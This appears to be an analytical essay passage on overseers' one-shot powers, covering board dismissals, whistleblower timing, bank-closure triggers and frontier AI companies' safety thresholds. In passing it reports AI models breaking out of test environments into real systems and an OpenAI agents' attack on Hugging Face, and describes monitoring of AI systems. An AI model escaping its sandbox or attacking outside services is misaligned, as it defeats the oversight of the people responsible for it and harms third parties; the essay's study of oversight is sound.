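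A board's power to dismiss a chief executive can weaken the longer it goes unused. In 1989 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described how managers can entrench themselves by steering a company towards projects that depend on their own skills and contacts, which makes them expensive to replace. A chief executive can become entrenched in this way without intending to. Altman's relationship with Microsoft was valuable to OpenAI, but it also meant that Microsoft sided with him in a crisis.

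Boards also seem to find it easier to remove a chief executive when the company is in trouble, even if the trouble isn't the chief executive's fault. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from among the best to among the worst, boards in that industry were roughly twice as likely to force out their chief executives. The researchers were testing whether boards judge ability fairly, and the result suggests that boards don't. Another possible explanation is that bad results make staff and investors readier to accept a change. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman when the company was more successful than it had ever been, so they didn't have that advantage.

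We can't conclude from Taylor's estimate that OpenAI's board was right to overcome directors' usual reluctance to fire a chief executive. He studied large, established companies, where employees seldom threaten to leave together for a rival. Most of a young AI company's value lies in a few hundred people who can easily find work elsewhere, so the real cost of a failed dismissal may be far above $200 million. Because directors tend to wait too long, a board has reason to start preparing sooner, but it still needs to prepare.

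### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

A head of state can also misjudge whether a decision will hold, even with an army to enforce it. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, an emergency power meant for war or a comparable crisis. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. The military issued a decree banning political activity, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly.

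Yoon had shared the plan with only a small circle, and most of his ministers learned of it that evening. Secrecy helped him surprise his opponents, but it left him with hardly any allies ready to defend the decision. The leader of his own party opposed it within the hour. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get into the National Assembly while crowds gathered outside, and at about one in the morning all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, and Yoon gave way at about half past four.

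The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The court held that there had been no emergency to justify martial law. It also found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Yoon and OpenAI's directors both prepared in secret to use a formal power, and lost their positions after the people they depended on refused to cooperate. The need for cooperation protected the country from Yoon's unjustified act, but it also defeated OpenAI's directors, who may have had a good case. Whether people go along with a decision depends on what they think of it and on what they expect everyone around them to do.

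In Seoul the law helped settle those expectations. Before the vote, a soldier who disobeyed was taking a personal risk and had to guess whether others would disobey too. After the vote, every soldier knew that the others had a legal reason to stand down.

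## Speaking out once: the insider's disclosure

A disclosure doesn't depend on cooperation in the way a dismissal or a decree of martial law does. Once an employee has given a document to a newspaper, the employer can't make it secret again. But an insider can only inform people, and somebody with more power has to act on the information.

An insider usually gets only one good chance to speak out. They usually lose their access and often their job, and what they know soon goes out of date. A researcher who leaves an AI company in January can describe January's models, but by autumn the company can truthfully say it has replaced them. An insider who persuaded nobody the first time will have little to add later, and people who dismissed the first warning are less likely to listen to a second.

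### Inside first, documents first, or public now

An insider who notices a danger can report it to a manager, keep quiet while collecting better documents, or go public at once. A manager who takes the report seriously can fix the problem faster than any regulator, or explain why the insider is mistaken. But the company then learns that somebody knows, and roughly who. If it has something to hide, it can restrict access to the files, stop putting things in writing and prepare its answer. Collecting documents quietly gives the company no warning, but the harm may happen before the insider has enough evidence, or the company may catch the insider.

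An invented example shows how the order of the insider's steps matters. Suppose the danger is real, and going public stops it 30 percent of the time without documents and 60 percent of the time with them. Collecting the documents takes three months, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that the company catches the insider, who must then proceed without the documents. Reporting to a manager takes a month and stops the danger 35 percent of the time. If the report fails, the company has had time to prepare, and going public without documents then works only 15 percent of the time.

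| Route | Chance of preventing the harm at a hazard rate of 5% a month | At 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Go public at once | 30% | 30% |
| Report inside, then go public | 43% | 36% |
| Collect documents, then go public | 44% | 27% |
| Collect documents, report inside, then go public | 54% | 27% |

When the danger is slow, the insider should collect documents before telling a manager, because the company can't hide what the insider has already copied. When the danger is fast, collecting documents is worse than going public at once. Reporting internally first is worthwhile only if the manager might listen. At the lower hazard rate, it is better than going public at once if it has at least a 20 percent chance of working.

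CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) argues that, in cases of corporate crime, a manager is more likely to listen to someone who could go to a regulator next. Rewards for outside reports strengthen that threat, but a large enough reward tempts employees to skip the manager and collect it. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the reward at first makes employees more likely to report internally, then less likely, until nobody does. America's securities regulator reduces the temptation with a grace period. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the regulator within 120 days, the regulator treats the date of the internal report as the date the employee came to it.

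Employees also differ in why they speak out. In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) modelled how employees would behave under competing psychological theories of their motives and looked for the best policy under each. The best policy depends on the motive, but in general a regulator should neither impose the largest possible penalties nor pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

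Severe penalties could backfire. An employee who cares about the public may keep quiet about a moderate fault if reporting it would close the company, while one with a grudge would be glad to see it close. An overseer whose only power is a full halt may therefore hear from the angriest employees before the most careful ones.

### How an intervention exposes its source

An overseer can expose an informant by acting on the information, even without ever naming them. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this with three players, whom we can treat as an overseer, a company and an insider. The insider sends the overseer a message that nobody can verify. The company can't see the message, but it can see whether the overseer intervenes and can threaten to punish the insider for an intervention.

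Suppose the overseer inspects the company after every complaint and never otherwise. An inspection then proves that somebody complained. The company can tell the one employee who knows about the problem that it will fire them if an inspector comes. If the threat works, the employee stays silent, no inspector comes, and the company never has to carry it out.

Now suppose that the overseer inspects 90 percent of the time after a complaint and 30 percent of the time without one, and that the insider complains with a probability of 20 percent. When inspectors arrive, the probability that somebody complained is

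(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18/0.42 ≈ 0.43

The company can no longer be sure whether the employee complained. If it carries out its threat, it will punish a silent employee in 30 percent of cases, which is expensive and makes staying silent less safe. To provide this protection, the overseer has to ignore one complaint in ten and carry out many inspections that nobody asked for.

An overseer who reacts too sharply to reports therefore ends up receiving none. In their working paper *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest getting insiders to complain first and only then increasing enforcement, without making each intervention more revealing about who complained. In the example, the overseer could start by inspecting 9 percent of the time after a report and 3 percent without one, and later raise those rates to 90 and 30. The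 ratio stays at three to one, so the company learns no more about the source from an inspection than before.

This advice is hard to follow with a power that can be used only once, because the overseer can't halt products at random to protect an informant. A halt that comes a week after a complaint makes the person who complained easy to identify. Routine inspections can protect the informant instead. If evaluators are in the building every month, the company can't easily tell whether they found the problem themselves or somebody told them where to look. So an overseer who hopes to learn from insiders needs regular inspections well before any decision about a halt.

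Harsh consequences can also make reports less believable. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who risk retaliation and sometimes have private reasons to accuse. Reports can become almost uninformative, and offences frequent, if conviction brings severe punishment and the court adds up the accusations to judge whether the defendant committed at least one offence.

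### What silence is worth as evidence

If a company is hiding a danger, its overseer may hear nothing, just as if there were no danger. In an earlier draft, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) call this "silent corruption". How much an overseer can learn from silence depends on how likely a worried insider is to speak.

Take the overseer in the running example, who puts the probability of danger at 0.3, and suppose that nobody reports a danger that doesn't exist. If an insider who knew of a danger would report it 80 percent of the time, hearing nothing lowers the probability to

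(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

If fear of punishment cuts the chance of a report to 10 percent, silence lowers the probability of wrongdoing only to 0.28, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it. Silence gives an overseer good reason to relax when employees don't fear punishment. A large workforce makes silence only a little more reassuring, because the same threat can deter everyone and each employee has a reason to leave the reporting to a colleague (the volunteer's dilemma).

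### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Corporate fraud provides the best data on who speaks out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied the 216 reported cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Shareholders, auditors and the securities regulator, whom people usually expect to find fraud, did not find most of it. In the 2007 draft, employees exposed 19 percent of the cases, industry regulators 16 percent and the media 14 percent. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 percent before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

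Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became known, 82 percent lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Money still encouraged disclosure. When a company defrauds the American government, an employee who exposes it can receive a share of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are common, and 14 percent elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. But their sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees noticed fraud and didn't report it.

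Most insiders seem to raise a problem within the company before they disclose it. The physician and lawyer Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues interviewed people who had helped the American government bring fraud cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to get the problem fixed internally.

The delay between noticing and reporting is harder to measure, because often only the insider knows when it began. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reviewed 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for its 2024 report. The median fraud had lasted 12 months before detection, and 43 percent came to light through a tip. Those months include time before anyone noticed as well as time when someone knew and kept quiet, so the typical insider's delay is probably shorter than a year.

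### Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg waited much longer. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, and had worked on a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The history was about 7,000 pages long and showed that several administrations had misled the public. In October 1969 he began copying it at night with a former colleague, Anthony Russo.

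Ellsberg first looked for an official who had the power to use the study. That autumn he gave part of it to William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee. Fulbright asked the Pentagon for the study, the Pentagon refused, and he did not publish what he had. Another senator, George McGovern, turned Ellsberg down in early 1971. Meanwhile the FBI had heard about the copying and questioned people who knew Ellsberg, so he could have lost the documents at any time.

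In March 1971 Ellsberg let Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter, read the papers. Sheehan later said he copied them without permission, so Ellsberg didn't choose the date of the disclosure. The newspaper began publishing on June 13. Two days later the government obtained a court order to stop it, but Ellsberg passed copies to other newspapers, which printed more before the Supreme Court ruled in the press's favour on June 30. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 after it emerged that men working for the White House had burgled his psychiatrist's office.

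Ellsberg's deepest regret was not speaking out in 1964. As a Pentagon official, he had seen cables that cast doubt on the government's account of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. Congress relied on that account when it passed a resolution authorising military action. Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted against the resolution, later told Ellsberg that it would never have left committee if he had released his evidence then. Ellsberg spent decades urging other officials not to wait, as he had, until a war was under way.

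If Morse was right, the delay was disastrous. About 400 Americans had died in Vietnam by the end of 1964, and more than 58,000 died in all, along with a far larger number of Vietnamese. But Morse was not typical of the Senate, and the House had voted for the authorisation unanimously. A new official with a few cables could easily have changed no votes, and he would then never have seen the 7,000 pages. Ellsberg was also judging his younger self by what he learned later about the war.

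Ellsberg's delay after 1969 is harder to defend, although he seems to have regretted it less. By then he had the documents, and waiting added nothing to them. Approaching Senator Fulbright was sensible, because a Senate hearing could have done more than a newspaper and a senator has legal immunity for what he says in Congress. But a few months would have been enough to see that it wasn't working. More than 6,000 American soldiers died in 1970 alone. Earlier publication might not have saved many of them, since the history stopped in 1968 and American troops kept fighting for a year and a half after it was published, but Ellsberg had nothing to gain by waiting.

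Ellsberg had also copied secret papers on planning for nuclear war, which he thought mattered even more than the Vietnam history. He decided to release the history first because the war was killing people every day. His brother buried the nuclear papers, but a tropical storm washed away their hiding place in 1971, and Ellsberg lost the chance to release them. He told the story in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017).

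### Leaving an AI company to warn the public

In 2024, OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

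Jacob Coxon's warning two years later reached far more people. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8, 2026 he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency", according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

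Coxon also got a second chance to be heard. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify on October 5, alongside representatives of the AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He mainly offered a judgement about where the industry was heading, which stays useful for longer than a document about one model, so he could keep making the argument even though he had given up his access to new evidence.

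His timing probably helped. That summer both companies had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slower pace. Coxon's readers could already see what he was worried about, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-signatories had no such incident to point to. But an insider who waits for an incident has to accept that it will happen, and if the danger does all its harm at once, the disclosure will come too late to help anyone.

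It is hard to say how much the warning achieved. Four days after Coxon's posts, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, though the summer's hacking incidents were already pushing him to do so. In late September, OpenAI signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI fired the three safety researchers discussed earlier. By late November, more than two dozen sources had told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

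The three researchers' case shows how a company can frighten people without meaning to. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, but put nothing in writing. A second researcher, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety groups. OpenAI told Huo that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with METR. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

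Their former colleagues can't check which account is true. An employee who suspects that the firings were a punishment will talk less to evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for each one. That makes later silence from OpenAI's staff weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The public also has few other ways to find out. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) campaign for whistleblowers, but the sequence of events they report in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* doesn't depend on their opinions. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks until outside investigators found it.

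### What the law protected in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written for insiders at the most advanced AI companies. It protects employees who report a breach of the law's safety rules, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the high threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees can be protected even if the company hasn't broken a law, but may not be if they report an early warning sign before it looks like a possible catastrophe.

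SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the authority to address the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report each month on the investigation. This makes it safer to report internally first, and if a second update has no substance, it is reasonable to go to the attorney general. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a congressional draft that could override SB 53.

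In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive applies to breaches of the law and to conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so it would not cover a danger that involved neither. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach.

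European insiders can go straight to the authorities, who normally have three months to respond. At the running example's hazard rate, a dangerous system has a 14 percent chance of doing its harm in that time. The directive handles this delay better than the American laws do, because it protects people who go public without reporting to anyone first if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example of such danger.

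The United States still had no federal law for AI insiders. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic, so an insider could speak much earlier than under SB 53. However, the wording may favour reporting internally first, since it is hard to accuse a company of failing to respond to a danger nobody has told it about.

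The bill would also void contracts that waive these rights, and a worker who won would get the job back with double back pay. But a fired employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department and might wait 180 days before they could sue. In the running example, a dangerous system has about a 26 percent chance of doing its harm within six months. Getting the job back would repair much of the insider's loss but would restore their access too late to act on many dangers.

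Grassley's bill was still in committee in June 2026, when he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, reported in September that the Senate had failed by a vote of 50 to 46 to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor, where senators could have voted on amendments. Grassley's bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but not reports to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

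## Fixing the trigger in advance

Somebody else must still decide whether to act on an insider's report, and that person may fear blame or face pressure from people who would lose money. One remedy is to write down a trigger, a condition on which the overseer will use the power, before any particular case comes up. Russell Alexander was asking for one in March 1976, when he wanted to know at what point officials would stop preparing to immunise everybody.

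The argument for triggers has four premises: overseers who decide in the moment tend to get the timing wrong, the trigger measures something that is a good guide to the danger, the overseer will obey the trigger, and it does no harm for people to know about it beforehand. Evidence on the first three comes from American bank supervision since the 1980s, and evidence on the fourth comes from four days in the Chinese stock market.

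### Why a good plan can fall apart

In experiments, people often stop too late when the possible loss is large, which supports the premise about timing. Economists have another argument for rules that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that discretion can be worse than a rule when other people act on what they expect an official to do. Before then, as Stanley Fischer explained in a 1988 review, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because an official who was free to choose could always do what the rule would have required.

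One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that building houses there instead of on a hill is worth 10 to the owners. A flood would do damage of 50, and a dam to prevent it would cost the public 30. The best plan is to have no houses on the plain and no dam. But once the houses are there, the government will spend 30 on the dam to prevent a loss of 50. The owners expect this, so they build the houses. They gain 10 and the public spends 30, so the country is 20 worse off than if a law had banned building on the plain, even though the government made a reasonable choice at every step. Economists call the original plan time-inconsistent, because it stops being the best plan when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

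A regulator who threatens to halt unsafe AI systems can have the same problem. In the running example, a halt that costs 20 is better than never halting, but if a year of growth raises the cost to 60, halting is no longer better. The threat will therefore lead a company that understands this to sign up customers as fast as it can. A binding trigger removes that incentive, because the company knows that having more customers won't prevent a halt.

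This argument for rules applies only if someone on the other side anticipates the overseer's choice. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* contrasts that situation with a "game against nature". An influenza virus can't anticipate what officials will do, so in an outbreak a trigger can only protect officials from their own poor judgement. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, Milton Friedman had defended rules on roughly those grounds, arguing that well-meant attempts to steer the economy could destabilise it because officials had imperfect information.

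But whoever writes the rule usually has even less information than whoever applies it. In the running example with a monthly test, the right threshold for a halt ranged from 0.10 to 0.79, depending on the size of the harm, the hazard rate and the losses from halting. A threshold set years earlier could easily be far from the right one.

### Closing banks before the money runs out

In the 1970s, American savings and loan associations lent to home buyers at fixed rates for up to thirty years, using deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay savers more than they earned from borrowers. By 1982 much of the industry was insolvent, judged by the market value of its loans. The government insured the deposits, and its supervisors could close an insolvent institution.

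The supervisors mostly practised forbearance, letting weak institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. They lowered the required capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, from 5 percent to 3 percent, and loosened the accounting rules. They did this because interest rates might fall, and because closing every insolvent institution in 1983 would have cost an estimated $25 billion, while the insurance fund had only about $6 billion.

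An institution with no capital left is dangerous because its owners have nothing more to lose. If it has deposits of 100 and assets of 95, closing it today would cost the insurer 5. If it stays open, the owners can make a bet with an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 25. The bet loses 5 on average, but the owners like it because they will have 10 if it succeeds and nothing, as now, if it fails. The insurer pays nothing if the bet succeeds and 30 if it fails, so the expected cost of waiting is 15, three times the cost of closing the institution today.

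Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, later put the total cost of the crisis at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Delay didn't cause all of that, since many institutions could no longer be saved in 1983 and property prices fell later. Still, the crisis is strong evidence that supervisors with discretion can wait too long, especially when closing a bank would expose their lack of funds.

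Congress responded in 1991 with a system of triggers called prompt corrective action. GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, writes in *Deposit Insurance* that the aim was to correct weaknesses in oversight that had added to the losses of the 1980s. The law sorts banks into five groups by their capital. A bank that falls below the required level must limit its growth and submit a plan for raising more capital, and the restrictions tighten as its capital shrinks. If its tangible equity, roughly the owners' money that could absorb a loss, falls to 2 percent of its assets, supervisors must normally close it within 90 days.

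If a bank's accounts were accurate, closing it when its capital fell to 2 percent of its assets would cost the insurer nothing, because its assets would still slightly exceed its debts. The financial crisis showed how inaccurate banks' accounts could be. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reported that more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion.

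GAO found that going through the triggers did little to reduce losses from failed banks, compared with those that failed without going through them. American Banker's *GAO* quotes the agency's explanation that trouble with a bank's assets, earnings or management usually appears before its capital falls. By the time capital has fallen far enough to set off a trigger, the bank may be beyond recovery. Capital is a lagging indicator, since a bank can know, for example, that a developer is struggling and still record the loan at close to full value until the payments stop.

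A 2011 review published by the Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately, but that a framework based on capital had inherent limits and that the economy had declined suddenly. Supervisors had mostly done what the law required, and the losses came from basing the triggers on capital, which was a poor measure.

Comparing failed banks with one another probably understates how useful the triggers are, because it leaves out banks that survived by raising new capital to avoid the restrictions. These banks may account for most of the triggers' benefit, but nobody can count them with confidence.

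Even a perfect measure loses most of its value if its result comes late. In the running example, waiting for the perfect test saves 12.8 if the result takes a month, but only about 3 if it takes a year. GAO urged the regulators to consider adding earlier warning signs, but early signs tend to be noisier, so they would also cause more false alarms.

### The Chinese circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. China introduced one at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading would stop for fifteen minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading would end for the day.

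The index fell 5 percent on the first day of trading, January 4. After the fifteen-minute halt, its loss reached 7 percent within a few minutes. On January 7 the index fell 5 percent within fifteen minutes of opening, and after the halt its loss reached 7 percent almost at once. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a rule can bring about the halt it provides for. In the paper's model, prices swing more sharply as the market nears the limit, which makes reaching it more likely. This is called the magnet effect. If an investor would lose 1 percent by selling now at a poor price but 4 percent by being locked in during a halt, selling is worthwhile once the chance of a halt exceeds 25 percent. Each sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone who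 still holds shares.

Studies of those two days reach similar conclusions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that rose to their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the circuit breaker.

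We can't tell from two days of panic how much of the fall the rule caused. Investors were also worried about bad economic news and a weakening currency, and prices kept falling after the regulator dropped the breaker. The rush from the 5 percent limit to the 7 percent limit is better evidence of a magnet effect than the fall as a whole. China's two limits were unusually close together, so the first halt served as a warning that the market was about to close. The American limits are 7, 13 and 20 percent. In March 2020 the American market hit the first limit on four days and never reached the second, although Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that he wondered whether such frequent pauses were necessary.

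Tying the halt to volatility instead of to a price level might also help. The theory in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that this would weaken the magnet effect.

Whether it does harm to announce the trigger in advance depends on how the people affected can best protect themselves. Traders who expect a halt get out of the market first, which brings the halt closer. A bank's owners can instead raise capital, which makes intervention unnecessary. An AI company that knows a rule is coming could improve its safeguards, or it could hurry to finish a large training run while that is still allowed. It could also make the danger look smaller without reducing it, for example by testing its models less thoroughly. Keeping the trigger secret would prevent some of this, but then nobody outside could tell whether the overseer had ignored it.

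### What AI companies say they will do at a threshold

Leading AI companies have published frameworks that set their own triggers. Each framework lists capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes what the company will do when a model has them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. One way to reach Critical is to speed up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided it publicly acknowledges the change.

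Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2025, relies on tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. When a warning comes, the company prepares a response, and it releases the model only if a review finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic has changed its promise the most. On publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said it would temporarily pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that May, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

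On February 24, Anthropic (2026) replaced that version with a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety goals and regular risk reports. In an April update, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. The policy includes stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

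A promise to pause binds a company, while a policy that only permits a pause gives it a freedom it already had. This looks like time inconsistency. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when the thresholds seemed distant, and became harder to keep as they came closer. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

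Anyone who relied on the company's promise in 2023 was relying on something the company could rewrite, whereas bank supervisors couldn't rewrite the 1991 law when it became inconvenient. The company could argue, perhaps rightly, that its circumstances had changed. If rivals won't stop, pausing alone achieves much less than the company hoped, and a promise to do something pointless isn't worth keeping. But rivals were also racing in 2023.

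### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The threshold that Anthropic had trouble ruling out concerns AI that speeds up AI development. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, safety work, outside scrutiny and law may all fall behind. Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 version depended on the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The threshold would be met if the company "observed or projected" two years' worth of growth in a single year.

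By July 2026 the threshold depended on how fast the models' capabilities were improving. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. AI doing research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues. Anthropic would also meet the threshold if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, which it said was not close to happening.

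The public part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read both versions and calculated from one of the private figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

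METR also made its own estimate, after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. It found that a combined benchmark score had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. A threshold of exactly two is in the middle of this range, so the estimate can't show whether the company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic already had, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

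On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It said it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold by itself.

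Relying on expectation is a sensible way to avoid the delay that made the bank triggers fail. Benchmark results, like a bank's capital, lag behind events. They show how fast research was going when the company built the models, and the next models may be well under way by the time the results confirm a doubling. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

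Outsiders can't easily check a trigger that depends on a company's expectations. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR saw forecasts for a future model but couldn't publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. A company that wanted to avoid its own trigger could likewise forecast slow progress in private.

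Anthropic didn't do that, and it announced the result at an awkward time. This counts in its favour, although securities law may have encouraged the announcement, because a company can be liable for leaving an important risk out of a prospectus. The announcement also didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans closer monitoring at this point, recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and further risk reports with outside review. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already completed one related goal by October, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that does better than hundreds of paid outsiders. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote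 that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The July version of the policy was current on December 2.

Amodei wrote that November that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also described first voluntary steps towards rules he wants Congress to adopt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

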